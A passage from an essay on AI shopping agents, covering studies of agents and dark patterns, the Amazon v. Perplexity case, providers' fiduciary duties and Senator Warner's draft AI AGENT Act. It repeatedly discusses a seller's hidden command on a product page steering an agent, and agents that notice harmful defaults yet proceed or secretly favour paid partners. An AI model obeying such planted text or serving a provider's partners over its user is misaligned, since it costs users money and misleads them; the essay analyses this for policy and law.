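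The agents often failed to fix problems they had recognised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 both noted that a box for sharing information was already ticked, and left it ticked. When a site slipped an extra item into the cart, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noticed the duplicate and checked out anyway. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' focus on finishing the task. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use stopped to ask the user before sensitive steps such as accepting terms of service.

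The second part of the study had 22 human participants. Each did eight of the tasks alone and oversaw Operator on the other eight by watching a recording of it at work. They could pause the video, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. The researchers chose Operator because it had done best in the first part. They didn't tell the participants that the study was about dark patterns.

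Across the sixteen tasks, participants avoided the dark pattern an average of 72 percent of the time when alone and about 85 percent when overseeing Operator. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in fourteen of the sixteen, but by their own figures avoidance rose in ten, stayed the same in four where everyone had already avoided the pattern alone, and fell in two.

The average also hides where people were making the decision. In the first part, Operator had avoided eleven of the dark patterns on its own and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks are the best test of an approval step:

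| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Preselected consent to a harmful setting | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that only appears compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Participants avoided these five patterns 54 percent of the time on average when overseeing Operator, up from 33 percent when working alone. In the other eleven tasks, the figure rose from 90 to 98 percent. An approval step therefore seems better than none, but participants still fell for the patterns that the agent left to them nearly half the time.

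Each percentage comes from only about eleven people, so the decline for registration may be due to chance. The study also can't show how much of the improvement came from the people and how much from Operator, because nobody ran Operator without oversight in the second part. Participants often protected themselves by skipping a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. They lost nothing by skipping, but a real user who cancels an order for a suitcase still needs one. The agents are out of date, though people's habits of supervision have probably changed less.

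Overseeing the agent also narrowed what participants looked at. They reported noticing no dark pattern 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had selected. One said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the site and decided they might be too small. Participants almost always checked when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, but a user can check everything about bag B on a confirmation screen without learning that bag A exists.

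A better screen would repeat the request and show the best alternative, so she sees "1.9 kg" beside "2.6 kg" before she approves. That would help against a false stock warning and perhaps against a hidden command, unless the command had also led the agent to leave A out. The study didn't test invisible text like that on B's page, which only the agent would read. Its participants could at least have found each dark pattern by looking at the page.

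### How an accurate shortlist can leave a user worse off

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a user can end up worse off with an AI than without one, even when she receives an honest shortlist and chooses from it freely. Such a choice would seem to be the best kind of consent.

The model has three products, of high, middle and low quality, and an online platform that hosts two of them. Without AI, a consumer sees only those two. An AI assistant searches all three and recommends the two that are best for her, given how much she values quality, and she chooses between them. An AI agent picks the best product, and she only approves the purchase. Sellers set their prices knowing which system consumers use.

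People in the model give too much weight to whatever stands out in a comparison, a tendency economists call salience. Guo and colleagues mention a well-known example from the retailer Williams-Sonoma. After it introduced a larger, more expensive bread maker, sales of its existing one increased, although the older machine's price and quality had not changed.

This can hurt a consumer. Suppose she values a premium suitcase at $300, a mid-range one at $240 and a basic one at $100. When price stands out, she counts only 70 percent of those values.

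1. Without AI, she compares the premium suitcase at $200 with the basic one at $80. The premium one costs 2.5 times as much but is worth three times as much to her, so quality stands out and she buys it. Her gain is $300 − $200 = $100.
2. With the assistant, competition lowers the premium price to $190, and she also sees the mid-range suitcase at $145. The premium one would now gain her $110 and the mid-range one $95, so the assistant is right to recommend these two and to rank the premium one first.
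3. The premium suitcase costs 31 percent more than the mid-range one but is worth only 25 percent more to her, so this time price stands out.
4. She scores the premium suitcase at 0.7 × $300 − $190 = $20 and the mid-range one at 0.7 × $240 − $145 = $23, and buys the mid-range one.

Her actual gain falls from $100 to $95, because she saves $55 compared with her original purchase but gives up quality worth $60 to her. Guo and colleagues call this the alignment paradox. The assistant ranked every product correctly, and her best option was on the list at a lower price than before. Total consumer surplus, the combined gain to all consumers, can rise even though consumers like her lose.

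If prices had stayed the same, an agent that chose directly would have bought her the premium suitcase for $190. But sellers might change their prices in response. Because an agent gives quality its full weight, the maker of a premium product may have less need to keep its price down, and in some markets in the model, delegation raises prices. The user's benefit from delegating therefore depends on how sellers respond.

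The model rests on strong assumptions, especially that the AI knows exactly what each consumer wants and that nobody deceives it. Its results show what can happen but not how often. They do show that a consumer can consent to a choice without benefiting from it. The consumer knew the prices and qualities and chose freely, so it is hard to see who could have wronged her. That would change if a platform noticed the pattern and put the mid-range suitcase on her list to draw her away from the better one.

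They also make the user's final say look less valuable as a safeguard. A user who chooses from a shortlist can catch an agent's error, but she also brings her own errors into the decision. For a request as precise as "the lightest bag under $200", she might do better to let a reliable agent choose and ask it to show her the runner-up.

### The publicity test

If users can't consent to every influence in advance, perhaps sellers and platforms should at least be open about what they do. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a rule from the philosopher John Rawls that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it would be unable or unwilling to defend publicly to its own citizens. They think a government that breaks this rule fails to respect people, and they use the rule to reject subliminal messages even in a good cause.

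The philosopher Luc Bovens thought that openness about a general policy was not enough, because a government could announce that it puts subliminal messages in television programmes and defend this in parliament, while no viewer could spot one. He therefore asked that a watchful person be able to detect each use of such a technique.

For a shopping agent, this raises the question of who has to be watchful. The user can't see the invisible text on bag B's page, and the agent may not recognise it as the seller's. Accurate specifications in a machine-readable format may be just as invisible to her, and nobody objects to those. The difference is that the seller would happily print the specifications on the box. An influence can therefore be hidden from the user without being wrong, but it is a bad sign if it would stop working once she or someone acting for her could see it clearly.

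The publicity test also applies to a seller's reasons. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" is true and anyone can read it. A seller who chose those words because they get some agents to accept a higher price would find it awkward to tell that to the people who paid extra, but a seller who wrote them because customers like to know would not mind explaining why. Outsiders can rarely tell these two sellers apart, so the test is more useful to a company reviewing its own plans than to a regulator.

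Disclosure doesn't necessarily remove an influence. Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), told people that a form about their end-of-life care had a default, and the default still affected what they chose. This is good news for defenders of nudging, because a nudge can be disclosed and lose little of its effect. But if a user's agent follows defaults almost every time, a notice may change nothing.

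### Openness in both directions

Sellers and platforms may also want to know whether a visitor is a digital assistant. The European Law Institute's Principle 5 would require disclosure when either side uses one. A possible model is a 2019 California law that requires people who use bots to communicate online to disclose it. A consumer may not know which shops her assistant visits, so the institute would require the provider to build assistants that identify themselves.

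Pattison and colleagues defend a similar exchange between agents and platforms. Platforms should disclose what access they give agents, what they block and why. Otherwise a user can't tell whether her agent found no better bag or a shop secretly blocked it, so she can't sensibly decide whether to change her agent or her shop. Agents should in turn identify themselves and the person who authorised them, so that a platform can distinguish a customer's agent from a program that copies the whole site.

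They make an exception where a person could have visited anonymously. A shopper can look at suitcases without giving her name, so her agent should be able to do the same. By default, the agent would say that somebody had authorised it, but not who. The shopper would have to identify herself at checkout, as she does now.

When an agent identifies itself, a site can show it a different page, with higher prices or a tactic that works on that model. Pattison and colleagues' principle can help to limit this risk. If agents have to identify themselves, it seems fair to extend what the platform owes in return to include disclosing any such differences. The institute's Principle 4 goes further and would generally stop traders from treating consumers differently because they use an assistant.

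#### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been fighting in court over disclosure and permission. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When the user asks Comet's assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store.

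Software can identify itself to a website with a short piece of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity chose not to use one that would have let Amazon detect when its assistant, Comet, was active and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026), Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop.

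In March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant, Comet, out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered those accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. On that view, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the shop, and the shop can refuse the agent its customer chose.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026). The judges noted that the federal statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, which means a person or a company. They reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

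Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the assistant "uniquely reckless", as reported in Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September. The August ruling therefore stands, and the case goes back to the district court.

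The ruling makes the user's permission matter more, but it doesn't establish that her permission overrides a shop's refusal. The judges decided only that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers. Retail Insight Network reports that they limited the decision to the facts before them and set no broader principles about AI agents or liability under other laws. Amazon might still enforce its terms of service against Perplexity or its own customers, or try to block the assistant by technical means.

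Amazon's complaint about Perplexity's secrecy was reasonable, and so was Perplexity's complaint about Amazon's power. Amazon can't protect its customers from rogue software that looks like an ordinary browser. Perplexity had little reason to announce its assistant to a company that had promised to block it. The exchange that Pattison and colleagues propose would address both complaints, but only if both sides accepted it, because a shop that blocks all agents will also block those that identify themselves.

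Treating the assistant as the user's tool helps her get into the shop, but it could hurt her later if a seller used the same reasoning to argue that she accepted whatever her tool accepted. She can consistently rely on the reasoning for access and reject the seller's argument, because authorising the assistant to visit Amazon does not mean she authorised it to follow a command that somebody else left there.

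### Whether it is enough to tell the agent

Delegation would be pointless if the user had to read everything her agent reads. This is a good argument for making disclosures only to the agent, in a form software can use. If the agent takes a "Sponsored" label into account, as agents in the mock shop did, the label works without the user seeing it.

The argument assumes that the agent can use what it learns. In the shopping experiments, agents made much better use of facts about the user's preferences than of a warning to ignore position. Tang and colleagues' agents sometimes noticed a harmful default but did not change it.

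The headphone seller could add a notice for AI agents that reads, "Some AI models overrate the wording on this page." The notice may help an agent that can correct for the wording, but an agent that can't will still pay the higher price, and the seller will be able to say that it disclosed everything. When the seller is exploiting the agent's own weakness, telling only the agent protects the seller more than it protects the user.

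Under American agency law, telling a human agent something normally counts as telling the person they represent, but not if the speaker knows the agent is acting against that person. A steered AI agent isn't disloyal, so the rule doesn't fit exactly. The reason behind it still applies, because in both cases the speaker knows the message is unlikely to help the person represented.

The user should therefore hear about influences that her agent can't be trusted to handle, through a channel that the agent doesn't control, because a steered agent may leave the important part out of its summary. The provider could run a separate program that checks pages for text that people can't see and puts a warning on the approval screen. A marketplace could state in the order confirmation that the seller paid for bag B's position. A user who reads this at 7:00 can still return the bag and tell her agent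 to ignore paid positions next time.

Users don't need a notice about every badge and photograph the agent encounters. Too many warnings would teach them to tap "approve" without reading even the important ones. For most purchases, it would be enough to tell users who paid to influence the choice, where the result departs from their request, and whether the agent found instructions that came from neither them nor the provider.

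Telling both the user and the agent about an influence would not always make it acceptable. If the seller of B used its confirmation email to admit to the hidden command, the user would be better informed and could return the bag. But she would learn only at 7:00 what the seller had done with her money at 3:01, and she had never agreed to it.

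## What the provider of the agent owes the user

The seller of bag B is a stranger to the user. Within limits, it can look after its own interests, partly because she has an agent to look after hers. The provider can't justify looking after its own interests in this way, because she came to it for help and gave its software her money and the authority to spend it. In case 7, where the provider has told the agent to favour partner brands such as bag B's, the user may feel more betrayed than if a seller had tricked the agent. Lawyers and philosophers explain this kind of complaint with the idea of a fiduciary, someone who must use their power over another person's affairs for that person's benefit.

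### What makes a relationship fiduciary

Suppose a trustee manages a child's inheritance. She has discretionary power, because she decides how to invest the money. The child is vulnerable, because he can't check her decisions or easily undo them. She has also undertaken to act for him, because she took the job knowing what it involved. Lawyers are in much the same position towards their clients, and so are brokers who buy or sell for someone else.

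Power over a vulnerable person doesn't by itself create a duty to act for that person's benefit. An employer's decisions can greatly help or harm an employee, who often can't do much about them, but the employer never agreed to run the business for her benefit.

Besides honesty, a fiduciary owes the beneficiary loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids her to put her own interests, or a third party's, before the beneficiary's. If the trustee invests the child's money in a company she partly owns, she breaches this duty even if the investment doubles in value, because her stake may have influenced her and the child has no way to tell whether it did. The duty of care requires her to use the skill and diligence that a prudent person would use in her role.

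### Lange's argument

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that companies owe fiduciary duties to people who use their AI assistants over long periods. He calls these companies developers, but he thinks the duties fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the assistant's behaviour. A provider that runs another company's model would therefore have them too. His argument goes roughly as follows:

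1. The developer controls the assistant's training, memory and behaviour, and its choices affect things that matter to the user, such as her time and her ability to make decisions.
2. She can't inspect the training data or the tests, so she can't protect herself from choices that the developer makes for its own reasons.
3. She relies on the assistant more as she tells it about herself and adapts it to her needs.
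4. By designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for her, the developer undertakes to act in her interest, whatever its terms of service say.
5. Someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interest, and on whom that person reasonably relies, is a fiduciary.

The fourth step is the easiest to doubt, because a friendly manner isn't a promise. Lange judges how strong the undertaking is by what the system is for, how much personal information it invites and how long people are meant to use it. He thinks a general-purpose assistant easily qualifies if someone has used it for months and given it her own instructions. A tool for a single session invites much less reliance.

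A user who installs a shopping agent to buy one suitcase may be better protected by the ordinary law of agency, which requires a broker to be loyal to a client from the first day. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the standard American definition, under which a fiduciary relationship arises when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. The paper warns against treating software as a human agent, and software can't agree to anything. But a provider that offers to buy things on the user's behalf has arguably agreed to act for her, using the software to do so.

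The law could hold the companies that design and deploy an AI assistant to the fiduciary standard, instead of the assistant itself. This also answers the objection that a tool, like a hammer, can't be loyal, as Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*

Lange derives four duties, and each has a fairly clear meaning for a shopping agent:

- **Loyalty.** The provider must not let its own or a partner's interests override the user's when it decides how the agent chooses.
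- **Care.** It must make competent decisions, and it must find out what it needs to know to make them. A provider that could learn how often hidden text misleads its agent, and doesn't try, has already failed in this duty.
- **Good faith.** It must use its control for purposes that fit what the user signed up for.
- **Candour.** It must tell her what she needs to know to protect herself, both at the start and when something important changes.

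Good faith is the least familiar of these. Lange imagines a developer that makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it believes this is good for them. The change costs the developer money and the developer announces it in advance, so it is neither disloyal nor secretive. Lange still objects, because people who had set up the assistant in their own way never agreed to the developer's view of how they should live. A similar update to a shopping agent would make it reluctant to buy leather for someone who had happily bought leather through it for a year. Lange gives developers much more freedom in designing a new product, since people can see what they are signing up for.

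#### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange requires a fiduciary with a conflict of interest to eliminate it if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it, which means keeping it from affecting her judgement. If she can't do that either, she must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

Lange applies this mainly to assistants that companies train to keep people talking. He proposes four ways to neutralise the conflict of interest: separating the staff who answer for engagement from those who design the assistant, having outsiders review the training, recording the basis for decisions that affect users, and naming the people responsible. He doubts that these would be enough at present. A financial adviser can separate her commission from her advice, but a company that trains a model on how long people stay builds its commercial interest into the model. Lange concludes that if nobody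 can separate the two, the company must stop.

If a shopping agent prefers partner brands because of a line in its standing instructions, the provider can delete that line. It would be much harder to remove a preference that the agent picked up in training because purchases from partners earned more.

### Whether a company can be loyal to its users

Lange's argument is a narrower version of one that Jack Balkin, a law professor, made about online platforms in general. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that platforms should serve their customers under constraints like those on doctors and lawyers (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). Balkin called such companies "information fiduciaries".

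Lina Khan and David Pozen criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). The directors of an American company already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. Khan and Pozen questioned how a company that makes its money by watching users and selling their attention could also be loyal to those users. A doctor may be tempted to order unnecessary tests but can earn a good living without them, whereas a platform that stopped exploiting its users' data might have to find another business. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such broad duties across millions of users, and feared that lawmakers who imposed them would feel less need to break up platforms or ban their worst practices.

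Balkin replied in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have to obey the law even when breaking it would be profitable. If the law created duties to users, shareholders would be entitled only to the profits the company could make while respecting those duties. He also saw no reason why lawmakers couldn't both impose these duties and enforce competition law.

Balkin's reply deals with the legal conflict better than the commercial one. Directors can't cite their shareholders as an excuse for breaking the law, but a company will probably look for ways around the rule if it has a strong reason to cheat and its customers can't see it cheating. The strength of that reason depends on how the provider gets paid. A provider that charges a subscription for its shopping agent earns nothing extra when the agent picks the wrong suitcase. A provider that offers its agent for free and relies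 on payments from sellers is much closer to the platforms that Khan and Pozen had in mind. Lange accepts that some businesses with conflicts of interest would have to change or stop, and he proposes his fiduciary duties as a supplement to regulation and competition policy.

#### An agent with several masters

An agent may also take orders from several parties, such as the company that trained the model, another company that built a shopping service on it, and the user. Riedl and Desai point out that the February 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, the developer's second and the user's third. It is hard to see how an agent that puts the user third could give her undivided loyalty.

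The purpose of the other instructions seems to matter more than their rank. A law firm can forbid its lawyers to help clients commit fraud, and a lawyer who obeys is still loyal to her client. But if the firm told her to recommend a bank because the bank was paying the firm, she couldn't obey and stay loyal. Similarly, a provider can stop its agent from buying illegal goods or spending more than the user has in her account. An instruction to favour partner brands is different because it settles the choice between bags A and B, which the user delegated to the agent.

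Lange would divide the duties according to who controls what, so two companies that share control of an agent would share the duties. The trainer would answer for the training and the provider for the standing instructions. This is fair in principle, but a user with the wrong suitcase can't tell which company caused the mistake, and each can blame the other. It would be more practical for the provider to answer to her for the whole agent and settle with the trainer afterwards.

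The law keeps human agents loyal partly by making them pay when they are disloyal. Software has no money to lose, so the penalties have to fall on companies. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts more generally that the usual methods of controlling agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on systems that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret.

#### Loyalty as a term of the contract

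Some scholars deny that fiduciary duties are special. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that they are ordinary contract terms, which courts fill in because the parties would have agreed to them if they had bargained over them. Lange mentions this view but doesn't try to settle the dispute. The dispute matters here because people can usually contract out of terms that courts fill in.

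Suppose an agent is free but prefers partner brands, and this costs the user $25 on one purchase in ten. If she makes 20 purchases a year, the preference costs her $50 (2 × $25). A loyal agent costs $6 a month, or $72 a year. She would save $22 a year by choosing the disloyal agent, and forbidding that choice seems paternalistic.

She has no way of finding out about the $50, because she sees what her agent bought and not what it passed over. The provider could estimate the figure by repeating a sample of purchases without the preference, but it has little reason to publish the result. So even on the contractual view, a line in the terms of service saying that "partners may influence results" does little to establish her agreement. To agree in any useful sense, she would need to know roughly how much the arrangement costs her.

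### When a commission is a bribe

In August 2025, the UK Supreme Court ruled on whether a business that arranges a deal for a customer owes her loyalty. The three cases, together called *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, concerned people who had bought second-hand cars on credit. The dealer arranged each loan, and the lender paid the dealer a commission that the customer knew little or nothing about.

The customers argued that these commissions were bribes. In English civil law, a payment to someone who owes another person loyalty is a bribe if it is made without that other person's informed consent, even if nobody thinks of it as corrupt. The person who was owed loyalty can then claim the amount of the bribe from either the payer or the recipient, and can usually get out of the resulting contract.

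The Court of Appeal had sided with the customers because it thought the dealers had to give them disinterested help. According to Bristows' *Hopcraft v Close Brothers Ltd*, the Supreme Court held that a duty to give such help wasn't enough and that the customers had to show a fiduciary duty of loyalty. Under the test quoted in CMS's *Secret commissions*, a fiduciary "acts for and only for another". The dealers didn't meet it because they were selling cars for their own profit and arranging the loans as part of the sale. Stephenson Harwood's *Fiduciary focus* (2025) takes the ruling to mean that fiduciary duties remain the exception in commercial life.

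One customer, Marcus Johnson, won anyway, under section 140A of the Consumer Credit Act 1974, which deals with unfair relationships between lenders and borrowers. His dealer's commission was 55 percent of the total cost of the credit, and the paperwork hid the dealer's close ties to the lender. Section 140A applies only to credit, so it wouldn't help someone who bought a suitcase outright. But Johnson's case shows that a hidden commission can be unfair to a customer even when nobody owes the customer loyalty.

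*Hopcraft* poses a problem for Lange's fourth step. The customers trusted their dealers, who were presumably helpful and friendly, but the judges didn't infer an undertaking from that. A provider whose agent chats warmly about finding the best deal could say that it has promised no more than the dealers did. Lange could answer that he is describing moral duties and how companies should organise themselves, not predicting what a court would award.

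An AI agent also differs from a car dealer in at least two ways. A dealer openly sells its own cars, whereas an independent shopping agent has no goods of its own to sell. And the dealers only proposed loans, which the customers then signed, while an agent with authority to buy makes the contract itself. Both differences make the agent's provider look more like a broker, who does owe loyalty. A marketplace that offers its own assistant is closer to the dealer, because its customers can see that it is also the shop. Meta's Muse is somewhere in between, since it buys from other companies' shops but Meta hopes to earn a fee on each purchase.

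Suppose the provider in case 7 is a fiduciary, and the maker of bag B secretly pays it $10 for every bag its agents buy. The payment would very likely count as a bribe. RPC's *The boundaries of bribery* notes that the claim is still available to anyone who can show a duty of undivided loyalty. The user could claim the $10 from the provider or from the maker. So a maker whose product page is honest may still have wronged her if it knowingly paid her agent's provider to prefer its bag.

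### Loyalty and partner brands

Riedl and Desai describe a case very like case 7. A user wants an item for less than $500. Her agent finds one seller offering it for $425 and another for $450, and buys from the second because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. She gets what she asked for, within her budget, and never learns about the cheaper offer. By the usual standards for AI models, the agent has been helpful and has done no obvious harm, but a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty.

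They compare it with sending someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, who finds them for $9,000, bills you for $10,000 and keeps the difference. You were willing to pay the full amount, but the saving was yours because he found it while working for you. The $25 likewise belonged to the user. A seller who charges her $450 has only asked a price she was free to refuse, but her agent was supposed to get her a better price if there was one.

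The company can create such a preference with a hidden standing instruction, but Riedl and Desai don't object to every instruction of this kind. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe its own company's instead. This is fine for an assistant that represents a seller, since a human salesperson may do the same. It is disloyal if the assistant claims to be shopping for the customer.

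The choice of suitcase in case 7 is a clearer breach than the $450 purchase, because bag B also goes against the user's request for the lightest bag. But the provider would have wronged her even if B had been just as light and cheap. Like the trustee with a stake in the company, the provider let someone else's interest influence a decision it was supposed to make for her.

The user has a complaint against the provider even if the agent ignores the provider's instruction and buys bag A. The provider had already agreed to act for her when it wrote the instruction, and Lange holds that deciding under a conflict of interest is itself a breach, whatever the outcome. A seller, by contrast, is a stranger to the user, so if its hidden command fails, it isn't clear that it has wronged her in particular.

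Riedl and Desai also consider an agent that pays more for a record player because the seller is committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause the agent was trained to favour. Nobody has paid for this preference, but they still see a conflict with loyalty, because the user pays for values that aren't hers. Lange would probably treat this as a question of good faith, and he might allow it if the agent had worked that way since the user signed up and she knew. But if she asked for the cheapest record player, the agent has disobeyed her under either view.

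#### Paid placement inside the agent

Most providers will want to earn something from shopping, and not every payment from a seller makes an agent disloyal. The test is whether the provider gains more from one choice than from another. The table uses made-up figures to show what the provider would earn from each suitcase under four arrangements.

| How the provider earns money | From bag A ($140) | From bag B ($175) | Extra reason to pick B |
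|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription from the user | $0 | $0 | None |
| Flat fee of $4 from any shop | $4.00 | $4.00 | None |
| Commission of 3 percent from any shop | $4.20 | $5.25 | $1.05 |
| $10 from partner brands only | $0 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The subscription eliminates the conflict. The flat fee removes any reason to prefer B to A, but the provider still gains if the agent buys something rather than nothing, and it may be tempted to leave out shops that refuse to pay. The percentage slightly favours expensive goods, even though every shop pays the same rate. A dollar or so per suitcase is a small temptation, but it grows over millions of orders.

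A provider that keeps the commission can try to neutralise it by hiding which sellers pay from both the agent and the people who design how it chooses. That wouldn't be enough if the provider trained the agent on revenue, because the agent could learn to favour sellers who pay without being told who they are. If the provider can't prevent this, under Lange's rule it must stop taking the commission or stop choosing for people.

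Labelled advertisements are easier to defend if the user makes the final choice. An agent could show her the two bags that best fit her request and, beneath them, a third marked "paid". She can ignore the third bag, and the provider hasn't let the payment affect its advice. If the payment moves a bag into the top two, the label isn't enough, because she will take the shortlist as advice about what suits her. Nor does a label help if the agent buys a bag while she is asleep, because she can't read it before the purchase.

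Erickson puts more weight on disclosure. An assistant that recommends small-business loans, for example, should reveal that payday lenders fund the platform. An assistant should disclose any conflict of interest that a reasonable person would think compromises it, and it may have to decline to answer if the conflict could do serious damage. Disclosure works better for advice than for delegated purchases. Lange also doubts that a warning at sign-up does much good, at least against an assistant that flatters its users, because people forget the warning or assume that it doesn't apply to their current conversation. A user who reads about partner brands at sign-up is likewise unlikely to remember them when she orders a suitcase months later.

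Principle 7 of the European Law Institute's 2023 report covers the parameters that an assistant uses, and Principle 8 covers conflicts of interest. It makes sense to read them together, because a user who has set weight as the most important parameter has little control if an instruction she can't see ranks partner brands above it.

### Care and steering by outsiders

An honest provider could be loyal to the user and its agent could still obey the hidden command on bag B's page. Whether the provider is at fault depends on its duty of care, which requires reasonable precautions but doesn't make it liable for every trick.

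Whether an agent meets the standard of a prudent person depends on the tactic used against it. A careful human shopper might well believe a false stock warning, so an agent that believes it hasn't obviously fallen short. No human shopper would obey the hidden command, because she would never see it. That danger comes from using software, which the provider chose to do, so it seems fair to expect the provider to guard against hidden commands with particular care.

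American courts sometimes decide whether a precaution was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under this formula, someone is careless if she skips a precaution that costs less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size. Suppose one purchase in a thousand exposes the agent to a hidden command that would work, and each success costs the user $35. The expected loss is 3.5 cents a purchase ($35 ÷ 1,000), so the provider should pay for a scan that costs one cent and catches nearly all such commands. It needn't pay for a human to check every page at $2 each, though the same check might be worth the money for an agent that moves people's savings. The formula doesn't account for the complaint a user has when her agent obeys a stranger but she loses nothing.

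Some precautions work whatever the cause of the error. Before paying, the agent could compare its choice with the request and notice that 2.6 kg is more than 1.9 kg. If it still had both weights, this check would catch the error whether it came from the false stock warning, the hidden command or the provider's own preference for partner brands. The check wouldn't work for a request for "a good suitcase", which gives the agent nothing definite to compare.

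The provider's duty to find out, as Lange describes it, matters more than any single safeguard. The provider, unlike the user, can run the agent on thousands of test pages. Lange thinks that a developer who says such monitoring is too expensive should let independent reviewers examine its costs and publish their findings. He also anticipates that a developer might evade the duty by designing its system to keep the developer from seeing the harm, and say that it did so for privacy. A provider that keeps no record of the pages its agents visit may be protecting its users or itself, and Lange would judge which by its reasons. He admits that the duty has a drawback, because a provider that watches for steered purchases has to watch what people buy.

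#### Whether the seller is less to blame

Suppose the provider skipped the one-cent scan. The seller of B might argue that part of the blame has now moved to the provider.

The seller is still at fault when the provider was careless, and the provider is still responsible for its carelessness. Just as a museum hires a guard because there are thieves, users need their providers to take care because some sellers write hidden commands.

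The user should get her money back only once. English courts can divide the cost between two parties liable for the same damage according to their responsibility, so a careless provider might have to pay part of it. The seller would then pay less, though its conduct would be just as wrong.

The provider's failure does count in the seller's favour when it helps show that the seller did nothing wrong, as when an agent gives far too much weight to a truthful badge. It also counts when a new model wrongly treats a phrase that happens to be on a seller's old product page as an instruction. But the seller is no longer excused after learning about this and leaving the phrase there because it sells bags.

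### The AI AGENT Act

US Senator Mark Warner has proposed turning duties like these into law. His AI AGENT Act would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms, defined in the June draft as those with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in a month. In return, the agents would have to serve their users in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026). Goodman describes the target as "double agents", assistants that seem to work for the user but really work for the platform. If an Amazon customer shopped through Alexa, Amazon would have to make sure Alexa acted in her interests.

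The discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out the duties in section 3(g). An agent:

- must not manage a user's purchases in a way that benefits the agent to her detriment, causes her reasonably foreseeable harm, or goes against her directions or reasonable expectations;
- must act with the care, skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position;
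- must not use her data for advertising, profiling or sale;
- must keep real-time records of what it does for her and show them to her on request;
- must not pass its authority to another company's agent without her specific permission.

No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive these duties. Terms of service that conflict with the duties also can't lower what counts as a reasonable expectation.

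The agent in Case 7 would break the first rule, because buying the heavier bag goes against the user's directions. The part about self-benefit fits less well, because the draft defines the agent as software, and software doesn't benefit from anything. A court would probably read the rule to cover the provider, but Congress could make that explicit in a few words.

The rule is also less strict than the one for trustees. If a provider earned a $4 fee when its agent bought bag A at the normal price, it would gain without detriment to the user, which the rule doesn't forbid. A trustee generally can't keep even a harmless profit from her position unless the beneficiary or the terms of the trust allow it.

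The ban on waivers rules out the free but disloyal agent that would have saved one user $22 a year. That is a loss to anyone who would have chosen it with full information, but it is probably worth accepting, since hardly anyone would have that information and many people would click "agree" without it. The user can still tell her agent to prefer a brand, and she doesn't need a waiver for that because the agent is following her directions.

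The user may learn less from the records than she hoped. A log of actions would show that the agent bought bag B at 3:01, but it might not show that the agent had seen a lighter one, or why it chose B. Goodman warns that reliable explanations of an agent's reasoning aren't available yet. She adds that it may be hard to tell an agent's honest mistake about what the user wanted from a preference for its own side.

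An auditor might get around this by testing the agent's choices instead of reading its explanations, as researchers have done with badges. She could give the provider's agent the same request a thousand times, switch which bag carries the partner's name, and count how often it buys each one. If the agent bought B in 90 percent of trials when B came from a partner and in 10 percent when it didn't, she could conclude that the partnership affects the choice without knowing the agent's reasoning. She still couldn't tell whether somebody instructed the agent to favor partners or the preference arose during training.

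Providers would have to register with the FTC, which would enforce the law and could strike them off. In setting fines, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation, so a provider that cost a million people $35 each would have committed a million violations. The draft lets users complain to the FTC but doesn't give them a right to sue. Providers would have to take reasonable measures to keep their agents within the rules and would be held responsible for a pattern of violations, so a single purchase that went wrong despite good safeguards would probably not count against them. Certification by an independent body would create a presumption of compliance, which the FTC could rebut. Goodman worries about relying so heavily on the FTC after the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can dismiss its commissioners.

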